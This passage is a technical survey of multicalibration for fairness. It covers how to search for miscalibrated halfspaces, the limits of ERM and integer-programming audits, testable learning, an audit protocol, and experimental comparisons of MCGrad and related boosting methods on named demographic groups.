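Suppose a predictor uses the values 0.2 and 0.6. Women contribute an error of 0.03, all at the first value, and smokers contribute 0.03, all at the second. If these are the only two groups in the class, the ordinary error is 0.03, since each group's total is 0.03. The swap error is 0.06, because it adds the error for women at 0.2 to the error for smokers at 0.6.

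The signs no longer cause difficulty, because each predicted value is a separate problem. One ERM call finds the group with the largest positive error at that value, and another finds the group with the largest negative error. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a small swap error guarantees a small ordinary one. But for a predictor with m values, the swap error can be up to m times as large, so the ordinary error may be small even when the swap error is large.

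For halfspaces over 30 features, a predictor with 20 values and ε = 0.05, Okoroafor's bounds give these figures, again without constants and logarithms:

| What one estimates | Examples | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, to within ε | 20,400 | about 1 million |
| Ordinary error, to within a factor of about 4.5 and a further ε | 12,400 | fewer than 80 |
| Swap error, to within ε | 248,000 | 40 |

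At a tenth of a second each, a computer could make a million calls in about a day. Rounding the predictions to ten values would cut the number to 1,024, though it could hide errors that cancel within a rounded value. The exponential growth is a serious obstacle only for predictors with many values. For halfspaces, the ERM call itself is the harder problem, because both estimates assume that each call finds the best halfspace, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee that. If a heuristic replaces the oracle, either method gives only a lower bound on the error it is meant to estimate, apart from sampling noise.

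### What a failed search proves

As the previous section explained, fresh data can confirm that a halfspace is miscalibrated however the search found it. In the earlier worked example, suppose a new sample contains 400 members of the proposed halfspace with a prediction of 0.3. If the prediction were right, about 120 of them would have the outcome, with a standard deviation of about 9. If 160 have it, the excess is 4.4 standard deviations. If we tested 1,000 candidates from the search on the same new sample, a threshold of 4.1 standard deviations would keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, and this halfspace would still exceed it.

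A search that finds nothing proves much less. A multicalibration algorithm usually stops training when its search finds no more errors. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), this stopping rule implicitly determines the class for which the guarantee holds. If the search is a linear regression, the algorithm has corrected the errors that a linear regression can detect, whatever class its users had in mind.

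Hsu and colleagues object to both usual ways of searching for halfspaces. They write that regression heuristics "do not even provide in-principle guarantees" and that integer-programming solvers are not a reliable alternative. In theory, a solver proves that no harmed group exists by ruling out every branch, but solvers get some of their speed from rounded arithmetic and complicated rules for discarding branches, and either can lead them to report wrongly that there is no solution.

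The constant M in the integer program shows how this can happen. M has to be large enough to relax the margin constraint for everyone the best halfspace misclassifies. If it is too small, the program excludes that halfspace and may report that there is no harmed group. If M is 1,000,000, z_i = 0.000001 is enough to cancel the required margin of 1, but a solver may treat that value as 0. Rounding can then also produce groups that aren't really miscalibrated. A simple count can detect those groups, but no similar count can confirm that there is no harmed group.

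### Algorithms that test their own assumptions

Hsu and colleagues' own answer, mentioned earlier, is to test whether the data have the properties that a learner's guarantee relies on. Testing for a Gaussian distribution directly is not realistic. As *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) points out, such assumptions can be hard or impossible to verify without prior information. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proposed a way around this in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022). Their framework, called testable learning, combines a test with a learner and makes two promises:

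- If the test accepts the data, the learner's rule is, with high probability, within ε of the best halfspace, whatever distribution the data came from.
- If the data really do come from the assumed distribution, the test will probably accept them.

According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), most methods of this kind first compare the data's moments (averages of powers and products of features) with those of the assumed distribution, then fit a polynomial to the labels.

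An auditor would run such a method on the residuals. If the test accepts the data and the learner finds no rule that is noticeably better than guessing, then no halfspace is badly miscalibrated. Regression and integer programming can't give this guarantee.

Fairness data will often fail the test, and when a test rejects the data, the auditor learns nothing about calibration. After scaling to mean 0 and variance 1, a Gaussian feature has an average fourth power of 3. The average is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute that half the population has, and about 8 for one that a tenth of the population has. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan also have a method for yes-or-no attributes, but it assumes that half the population has each attribute and that the attributes are independent. Race, sex and marital status in a real dataset do not meet these assumptions. *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces* (2023) gives a more flexible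 test that must accept every distribution in a family.

The other obstacle is running time. For Gaussian data, testing adds little to the running time of learning, but learning already takes time about d^(1/ε²), as *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) notes. For yes-or-no attributes, the exponent is about 1/ε⁴, or 10,000 at ε = 0.1. Researchers have looked for faster methods that guarantee only an error within a constant multiple of the best halfspace's, but such guarantees are nearly useless for residuals, as explained earlier. For now, testable learning answers Hsu and colleagues' objection in principle, but few auditors could use it on a real dataset.

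### An audit protocol

An auditor who can't guarantee that the search will succeed can still measure how well it works. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, although their groups are not halfspaces. They divide people into "pockets" whose members are similar in the features that predict the outcome, and check the average error in each.

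**The audit needs separate data.** Modenesi and colleagues use 40% of the data to develop the predictor, 30% to find groups and 30% to test them. They assign each hospital to a single part because its patients tend to resemble each other. They look at the audit outcomes only once, after fixing the predictor, the groups and the statistical settings. If the developers correct the predictor in response to an audit, they need new data for the next audit.

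**It helps to search in several ways.** One of Modenesi and colleagues' two methods uses a random forest, which treats two people as similar if many of its trees put them in the same final branch. This can blur an error that follows a single strongly predictive feature, so they add a second method based on a linear model. Neither method uses the predictor's errors to form pockets, so the same pockets can be used to compare several predictors, but some errors are hard to find. When the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, their audit did worse than one using groups formed from the predictor's residuals.

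An audit of halfspaces should therefore search the residuals directly, using the combination of methods recommended in the previous section. It should also check pockets, because a badly served group may not be a halfspace. In synthetic data based on the care-management system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Modenesi and colleagues found that the predictor had no detectable error overall, but understated illness in a pocket with a third of the patient-years and overstated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in that pocket, and there was also a gap between Black and white patients within it. An average for all Black patients would combine these two separate problems.

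**An auditor can test the search by planting violations and counting how many it finds.** The auditor first replaces the real outcomes with artificial ones, drawing each person's outcome with the probability that the predictor assigns. The predictor is then perfectly calibrated on every group, so any violation the audit reports is a false alarm. Next, the auditor raises the true probability for the members of one halfspace by, say, 0.05, draws new outcomes and runs the search again. Repeating this with halfspaces of different sizes shows what the search can detect. The planted halfspaces should include some that a linear fit misses, such as those that depend on a combination of race and sex, or those in which a few extreme values hide the error.

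If a search finds all 60 planted halfspaces of some type, it probably misses fewer than 5% of that type. This gives little evidence about other types, so a search could pass and still miss the alternating stripes used in the hardness proofs.

Modenesi and colleagues tested their audit in a similar way. In 17 simulated settings with an error planted for one demographic group, the audit located the error better than the strongest alternative grouping in 15. In 15 settings with a smaller error planted for everyone in some region of the data, it beat every available alternative in 12. The false alarm rate was usually about 5% or less, but it was higher when the data came from a few large clusters, such as hospitals, and those cases needed a stricter threshold.

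**An audit should report an interval for the average error of every named group.** These groups don't need a search, so the audit can show that their errors are small, as well as find large ones. If a group's interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05, the data rule out an average error of 0.05 or more in either direction. With 20 groups, each interval must extend about three standard errors on either side of its estimate for all 20 to be correct with 95% probability.

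Suppose the audit uses 30% of the ACS Income data, or about 59,000 people. American Indians make up 0.66% of the dataset, so the audit would include about 390 of them, and the interval would extend at most 0.077 on each side. Reducing this to 0.05 could take about 900 people from this group.

Errors at different predicted values can cancel in a group's average, so the auditor should also divide each large group by prediction, which takes much more data. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) showed that the sample size must grow as 1/(ε²γψ), where ε is now the accuracy within each part of a group, γ is the share of the population in the smallest group, and ψ is the smallest share of any group that falls in a single range of predictions. If the smallest group is 5% of the population and each range contains at least 10% of each group,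 then ε = 0.05 requires about 80,000 examples, before constants and logarithms, and only 400 of them would fall in the smallest part.

In small groups, noise alone can make the usual calibration error look large. The artificial outcomes from the planting step show how large it would be for a perfectly calibrated predictor. Tied predictions can also distort the error, especially after a correction that leaves only a few distinct values. Suppose 100 people all have a prediction of 0.5, exactly half have the outcome, and the file lists those without it first. A program that sorts people by prediction and cuts the list into ten equal bins will put only people without the outcome in the first five bins and only people with it in the last five. It will report an error of 0.5 when the true error is 0. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found a similar problem in an audit of deepfake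 detectors. Handling ties correctly reduced the measured error of every subgroup by a factor of two to four.

Some groups will be too small to test. Modenesi and colleagues require at least 100 people in the audit data for most comparisons, with at least ten expected cases with the outcome and ten without it. On MEPS, with about 3,300 households in the audit, any group with less than 3% of the households would fall short. The audit should list these groups as untested, because readers could otherwise assume they passed.

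## Whether searching a wider class has helped the named groups

Calibrating on halfspaces can give the named groups the same guarantee as calibrating on them directly, so only experiments can show which works better. The closest experiments used searches over decision trees instead of halfspaces. A wide search that ignored the list of named groups reduced errors on those groups about as much as methods that used the list, but what appears to be the same search, restricted to the named groups, usually did slightly better. The wide search's clearer advantages were more accurate predictions overall and much smaller errors on unlisted groups.

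### How a wider search could help

Suppose half of a hospital's female patients live alone. Of these, 50% return, compared with 10% of the others, so 30% of the women return overall. A prediction of 0.3 for every woman is calibrated on women and has a mean squared error of 0.21. A search over halfspaces could find the women who live alone and change the predictions to 0.5 for them and 0.1 for the others, which lowers the error to 0.17.

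The calibration error on women is zero before and after this change. Worst-group calibration error, the measure Hansen and colleagues asked about, would therefore not improve, even though the hospital could now offer follow-up visits to the women who need them most.

The finer predictions also stay more accurate if the mix of patients changes. If 80% of next year's female patients live alone, and the rates for the two kinds of women stay the same, the overall rate for women will be 42%. The old predictor would be wrong by 12 percentage points on women, while the new one would still be right on average. Tax and colleagues caution that multicalibration protects against only some changes of this kind.

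A wide search can also use the proxies discussed earlier to reach groups whose defining attribute is missing from the data. Calibrating directly on such a group is impossible.

Making a class larger does not guarantee any of these benefits, because a wider class is useful only if it contains groups whose outcomes differ. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a class of a huge number of randomly chosen groups. Each group has about the same outcome rate as the population, so a predictor that gives everyone the population average is already nearly multicalibrated.

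### How it could make things worse

Every correction is estimated from a limited sample. Suppose we shift the predictions of n people by their observed average residual. If their true average residual is δ and their outcome rate is p, the shift lowers their mean squared error by δ², but sampling noise adds back about p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, the correction helps on average only if |δ| is above 2.3 percentage points for a group of 400 people, or above 9 points for a group of 25.

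A search increases this risk because it picks out the groups with the largest apparent errors. If 1,000 separate groups of 400 people all have a correct prediction of 0.3, the largest apparent error among them will typically be nearly 8 percentage points. An algorithm that adjusted for that error would change the group's prediction to about 0.22 or 0.38. With only 20 groups, the largest apparent error would typically be about 5 points. If many of the wrongly corrected people belong to a small named group, that group ends up worse off.

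The search may also miss an error in a named group that a direct check would find, as in the earlier example of black women and a linear fit. Checking the named groups in every round, as recommended above, avoids this, but an experiment that does so can't show whether searching the wide class alone would have been enough.

### Searching by regression

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou connected corrections of this kind to boosting in 2019. Globus-Harris, Harrison and their co-authors worked out the connection for squared error and turned it into a simple algorithm:

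1. Take everyone with the same prediction v and fit a regression from the chosen class to their outcomes.
2. Replace v with the regression's predictions, and do the same for every other level set.
3. Round all predictions to multiples of 1/m, and repeat until the squared error stops falling.

The algorithm works for the same reason as the original one. If a function in the class correlates with the residuals in a level set, adding a multiple of it to the predictions lowers the squared error there. The paper's theorem also covers the converse: if the predictor is calibrated and some function h in the class has a mean squared error lower than v's by at least a, then the average product of h and the residuals is at least a/2. Once no regression can improve on the current predictions, any remaining miscalibration can't be detected using functions in the class.

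The theorem requires that we can multiply any function in the class by a constant and add another constant without leaving the class. Linear functions and regression trees have this property. So do rules that assign one number to everyone in a halfspace and another to everyone outside it. The theorem therefore covers halfspaces if we can find the best such rule, which is the same learning problem as before.

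Globus-Harris and colleagues also show when calibration on one class carries over to another. Roughly, on any part of the population where some function in the second class predicts outcomes better than a constant does, some function in the first class must do so too. This holds when the first class is halfspaces and the second is bounded linear functions because, as explained earlier, if a linear score is related to the residuals, so is some cut-off on that score.

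Linear functions don't meet the condition relative to halfspaces. As the two earlier examples show, a linear fit can entirely miss a badly miscalibrated halfspace, so success with linear regression doesn't imply calibration on halfspaces.

### MCGrad

MCGrad, developed by Tax and colleagues, uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the remaining errors. The trees receive the current prediction as an extra feature, so MCGrad doesn't need a separate regression for each level set. For example, a tree that splits on both age and the prediction can raise older people's predictions that are currently between 0.2 and 0.4 and leave all others unchanged.

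As in the original algorithm, one correction can undo another, so MCGrad runs in rounds, each starting from the previous round's predictions. It stops when the log loss on held-out data stops falling. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If the first round raises the held-out loss, MCGrad keeps the original predictor.

Feeding back the prediction creates a risk of overfitting. Among people with very low predictions, a few dozen may all lack the outcome by chance, and a tree that isolated them would push their predictions towards zero. MCGrad prevents this by requiring the sum of p(1 − p) over the people in each final branch to be at least 20. A branch therefore needs 80 people if their predictions are 0.5, and about 2,000 if they are 0.01. In the largest experiment, with 3.2 million people, lowering the minimum sum to 0.001 raised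 the worst error among the named groups from 0.014 to 0.020.

The same rule makes small groups hard to correct. Credit Default has only 225 married people over 60. At a prediction of 0.2, a branch needs 125 people, so MCGrad could hardly give this group separate corrections at different predicted values. The stopping rule doesn't protect small groups either, because it uses the loss over the whole population.

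### Why corrections must apply to a range of predictions

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse a general version of this procedure. In each round, a learner fits the outcomes using the features and the current prediction. The procedure stops when a round lowers the mean squared error by less than α. The guarantee depends on which corrections the learner can make. For groups, and assuming an exact learner, the results are:

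| Corrections the learner can make | Guarantee when it stops |
|---|---|
| Shift everyone in a group | multiaccuracy error at most √α |
| Shift the group's members in one of K equal ranges of prediction | multicalibration error at most K√α + 1/K |
| Shift them up in some ranges and down in others, all at once | multicalibration error at most √α + 1/K |

The term 1/K comes from rounding the final predictions to K values. With K = 40, the procedure could need up to 2.56 million rounds to guarantee an error of 0.05 using the corrections in the second row, but at most 1,600 using those in the third.

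An example from the paper shows what goes wrong without ranges. There is one feature, x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome rate is 0.4 when x is below 0.5 and 0.6 when it is above. If the learner can only add linear functions of x, its best predictor is 0.35 + 0.3x. (The paper gives 0.2 + 0.6x, which has a larger squared error, but its conclusion still holds.)

| x | Predictions | Average prediction | Actual rate | Average residual |
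|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | 0.35 to 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.4 | +0.025 |
| 1/6 to 1/2 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.05 |
| 1/2 to 5/6 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.6 | +0.05 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.6 | −0.025 |

Adding another linear function can't reduce the squared error, so the procedure stops with a calibration error of about 0.04 over the whole population. A learner that could change the predictions between 0.5 and 0.6 without changing the others would raise them by 0.05, and the procedure would continue.

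Trees can make such corrections because they can split on the prediction. Even the depth-2 trees that Jin and colleagues used are deep enough when each group has its own marker. One tree can shift the predictions of group members at or above a, and another can undo the shift for those at or above b, so that only members with predictions between a and b are corrected.

A halfspace can't do this by including the prediction as a feature. For example, the group of people aged 60 or over with predictions of at least 0.5 is defined by cut-offs on two numerical features, so no single halfspace matches it, as with the earlier group defined by age and income. A halfspace method must therefore search each range of predictions separately, as the original algorithm does, or combine its halfspaces with splits on the prediction.

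Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also bound how much data the procedure needs when it uses trees. For ten features, depth-2 trees, 40 ranges and 20 rounds, the formula gives about 10^14 examples for an error of 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments all used far fewer, so the bound can't explain why the method works in practice.

Haimovich and colleagues (2026) separately analyzed MCGrad. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, the analysis bounds the average error over a finite collection of functions. Such a bound provides little protection for any particular group. If one group out of 1,000 has an error of 0.1 and the others have none, the average is 0.0001.

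### Results on the named groups

Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on Hansen and colleagues' five tabular datasets and six other tasks based on US Census data. They used logistic regression as the base model throughout. Each dataset had fewer than 15 named groups, of the kind Hansen and colleagues had defined. MCGrad received the features that define these groups but not the list of groups.

| Method | What it searches | Uses the list of groups | Average fall in the named groups' error |
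|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | nothing, since it uses only the prediction | no | 16% |
| Original algorithm | the named groups | yes | 36% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | depth-2 trees with a marker for each group | yes | 51% |
| MCGrad | trees over all features | no | 54% |

The error here is the largest value, across the groups, of a group's calibration error divided by the standard deviation that chance alone would produce. A single perfectly calibrated group scores about 1.6 on average. This measure gives more weight to large groups, so a calibration error of 0.05 scores ten times as high in a group of 40,000 people as in a group of 400.

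The paper also reports the worst-group smoothed error, which doesn't have this built-in preference for large groups:

| Task | No correction | Original algorithm | Jin and colleagues' method | MCGrad, group features | MCGrad, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.050 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| Health insurance | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Public health insurance | 0.103 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
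| Travel time | 0.169 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| Mobility | 0.065 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.035 |
| HMDA | 0.047 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.057 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Credit Default | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| MEPS | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.076 |

The "group features" column is the most informative here, although the paper doesn't explain the label. The label suggests that this version of MCGrad used only the prediction and the features that mark the named groups. Its overall accuracy is close to that of Jin and colleagues' method, which supports this reading. If the reading is right, the last two columns compare a narrow search with a wide one, using the same procedure and data.

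The narrow search had the lower error on seven of these nine tasks, although the difference on HMDA is negligible. It also did better on the two income tasks that the table leaves out, with errors of 0.015 against 0.031 for the whole country and 0.034 against 0.050 for California. By Tax and colleagues' measure, it reduced the error by about 58% on average, compared with 54% for the wide search. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, but the narrow search did better fairly consistently. When the groups are known, searching more widely appears to make their calibration slightly worse.

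Ignoring the list does little harm, however. The wide search's error was never more than about 0.016 above the narrow search's, and it was lower than the original algorithm's on eight of the 11 tasks, even though that algorithm corrects the named groups directly. The choice of procedure seems to matter more than the choice of class.

The comparison with other methods probably favours MCGrad somewhat. Tax and colleagues had chosen its default settings using 35 datasets, but they ran Jin and colleagues' method with a software library's default settings and tried only four settings for the original algorithm.

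Repeated rounds also greatly reduced the worst-group error. On the health insurance task, the error was 0.052 when the method stopped after one round, compared with 0.011 for the full method. Some of this improvement may come from the extra trees that later rounds add.

Tax and colleagues argue that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive. The two studies agree on the smaller datasets. On MEPS, isotonic regression had the lowest worst-group error, at 0.071, and on Credit Default no method lowered the error by more than about 0.001. Isotonic regression did much worse on most of the large Census tasks, which combine a great deal of data with a linear base model. Hansen and colleagues wrote that logistic regression usually needs no multicalibration, but the original algorithm clearly improved it on their two largest tabular datasets,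 ACS Income and HMDA.

### Accuracy and unlisted groups

The wide search had a lower log loss than the narrow one on all 11 tasks. On the national income task, the wide search reduced the loss from 0.471 to 0.392, while the narrow search reduced it to 0.461. This is the kind of gain illustrated by the example of women who live alone. But the paper reports log loss only for the whole population, so we can't tell how much of the gain went to the named groups.

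Some of the improvement also comes from replacing a weak model. Boosted trees trained from scratch on the same features would probably have beaten logistic regression too. A fairer test would start from boosted trees and compare correction over a narrow class with correction over a wide one.

Tax and colleagues also measured the error on many groups that they generated by combining features. MCGrad reduced this error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for Jin and colleagues' method, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. On the mobility task, the narrow search, which corrected only the named groups, did not reduce the error score (52 before, 55 after), while the wide search reduced it to 6.

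Evidence from Meta suggests that the gains in accuracy aren't limited to linear models. Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 27 models in live use, all of them boosted trees with Platt scaling, and it did significantly better on 24. On another platform, it improved the log loss of 89% of 120 models. But calibration error rose by about 8% or more in a tenth of those models, and by 26% or more in a tenth of a later sample of 65. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in how engineers had set up the training and test data. They don't report the errors for named groups in any of these models.

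Jin and colleagues found large gains in their own experiments, but their method requires a list as input, so the experiments can't show whether a wide search works without one.

### What large neural networks may already achieve

Błasiok and colleagues proved in 2023 that minimising loss over large enough neural networks gives multicalibration over the functions that smaller networks can compute. Suppose the best network of some size has an average error of δ on the members of a group whose predictions fall within some range, and these people make up a share γ of the population. Correcting their predictions would lower the mean squared error by γδ². A somewhat larger network could compute the original prediction, check whether the person is one of them and apply the correction. If no network of that larger size lowers the mean squared error by γδ², the original network can't have an average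 error of δ on these people.

A single neuron that switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold can compute a halfspace, so halfspaces are among the simplest functions a neural network can compute. The theorem therefore suggests that a well-trained network may already be nearly calibrated on halfspaces and on most named groups. That would leave little for a halfspace search to improve, and it fits Hansen and colleagues' finding that neural networks on tabular data rarely needed correction.

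The theorem has limits, though. Hansen and colleagues point out that it relies on an idealised form of training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon add that it doesn't say how small the smaller networks must be. A nearly minimal loss also says little about small groups:

| Group's share | Error within the group | Loss reduction from correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.00125 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0005 |
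| 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.00005 |

A network whose loss is within 0.001 of the minimum could still have the errors in the last two rows. Any remaining gain is therefore likely to be in small groups, where a wide search has the least data and is most likely to flag noise as error.

### Which results apply to halfspaces

The experiments of Tax and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues apply directly only to trees. Each split in their trees uses a single feature, which suits the named groups. Two splits are enough to pick out black women, or people in their thirties, who aren't a halfspace over age. But a tree can only approximate a halfspace that combines many features, using a staircase of splits. Fast software for building trees is widely available, whereas no efficient method can guarantee finding a miscalibrated halfspace. A halfspace search would therefore probably help the named groups less than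 MCGrad did.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's guarantees allow any class of groups, including halfspaces. Their bound on the data needed for trees also covers trees that split on halfspaces, because the proof treats every split as a general linear threshold.

They also analyse a stronger condition, level-set multicalibration, which for linear scores requires calibration among people whose score and prediction each fall within a given range. Combining the ranges above a cut-off gives a halfspace, so this condition implies multicalibration over halfspaces. To achieve it, the learner must be able to correct the predictions for everyone whose score falls in a chosen range. Finding the right score and range is at least as hard as finding a miscalibrated halfspace, and all these guarantees assume a learner that can do it.

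Kearns and colleagues searched over halfspaces but measured false positive rates on the training data, not calibration on new people. Hansen and colleagues proposed an experiment but left it to future work, and neither Tax and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues ran it. None of these studies tests whether calibrating on halfspaces lowers calibration error for the named groups.
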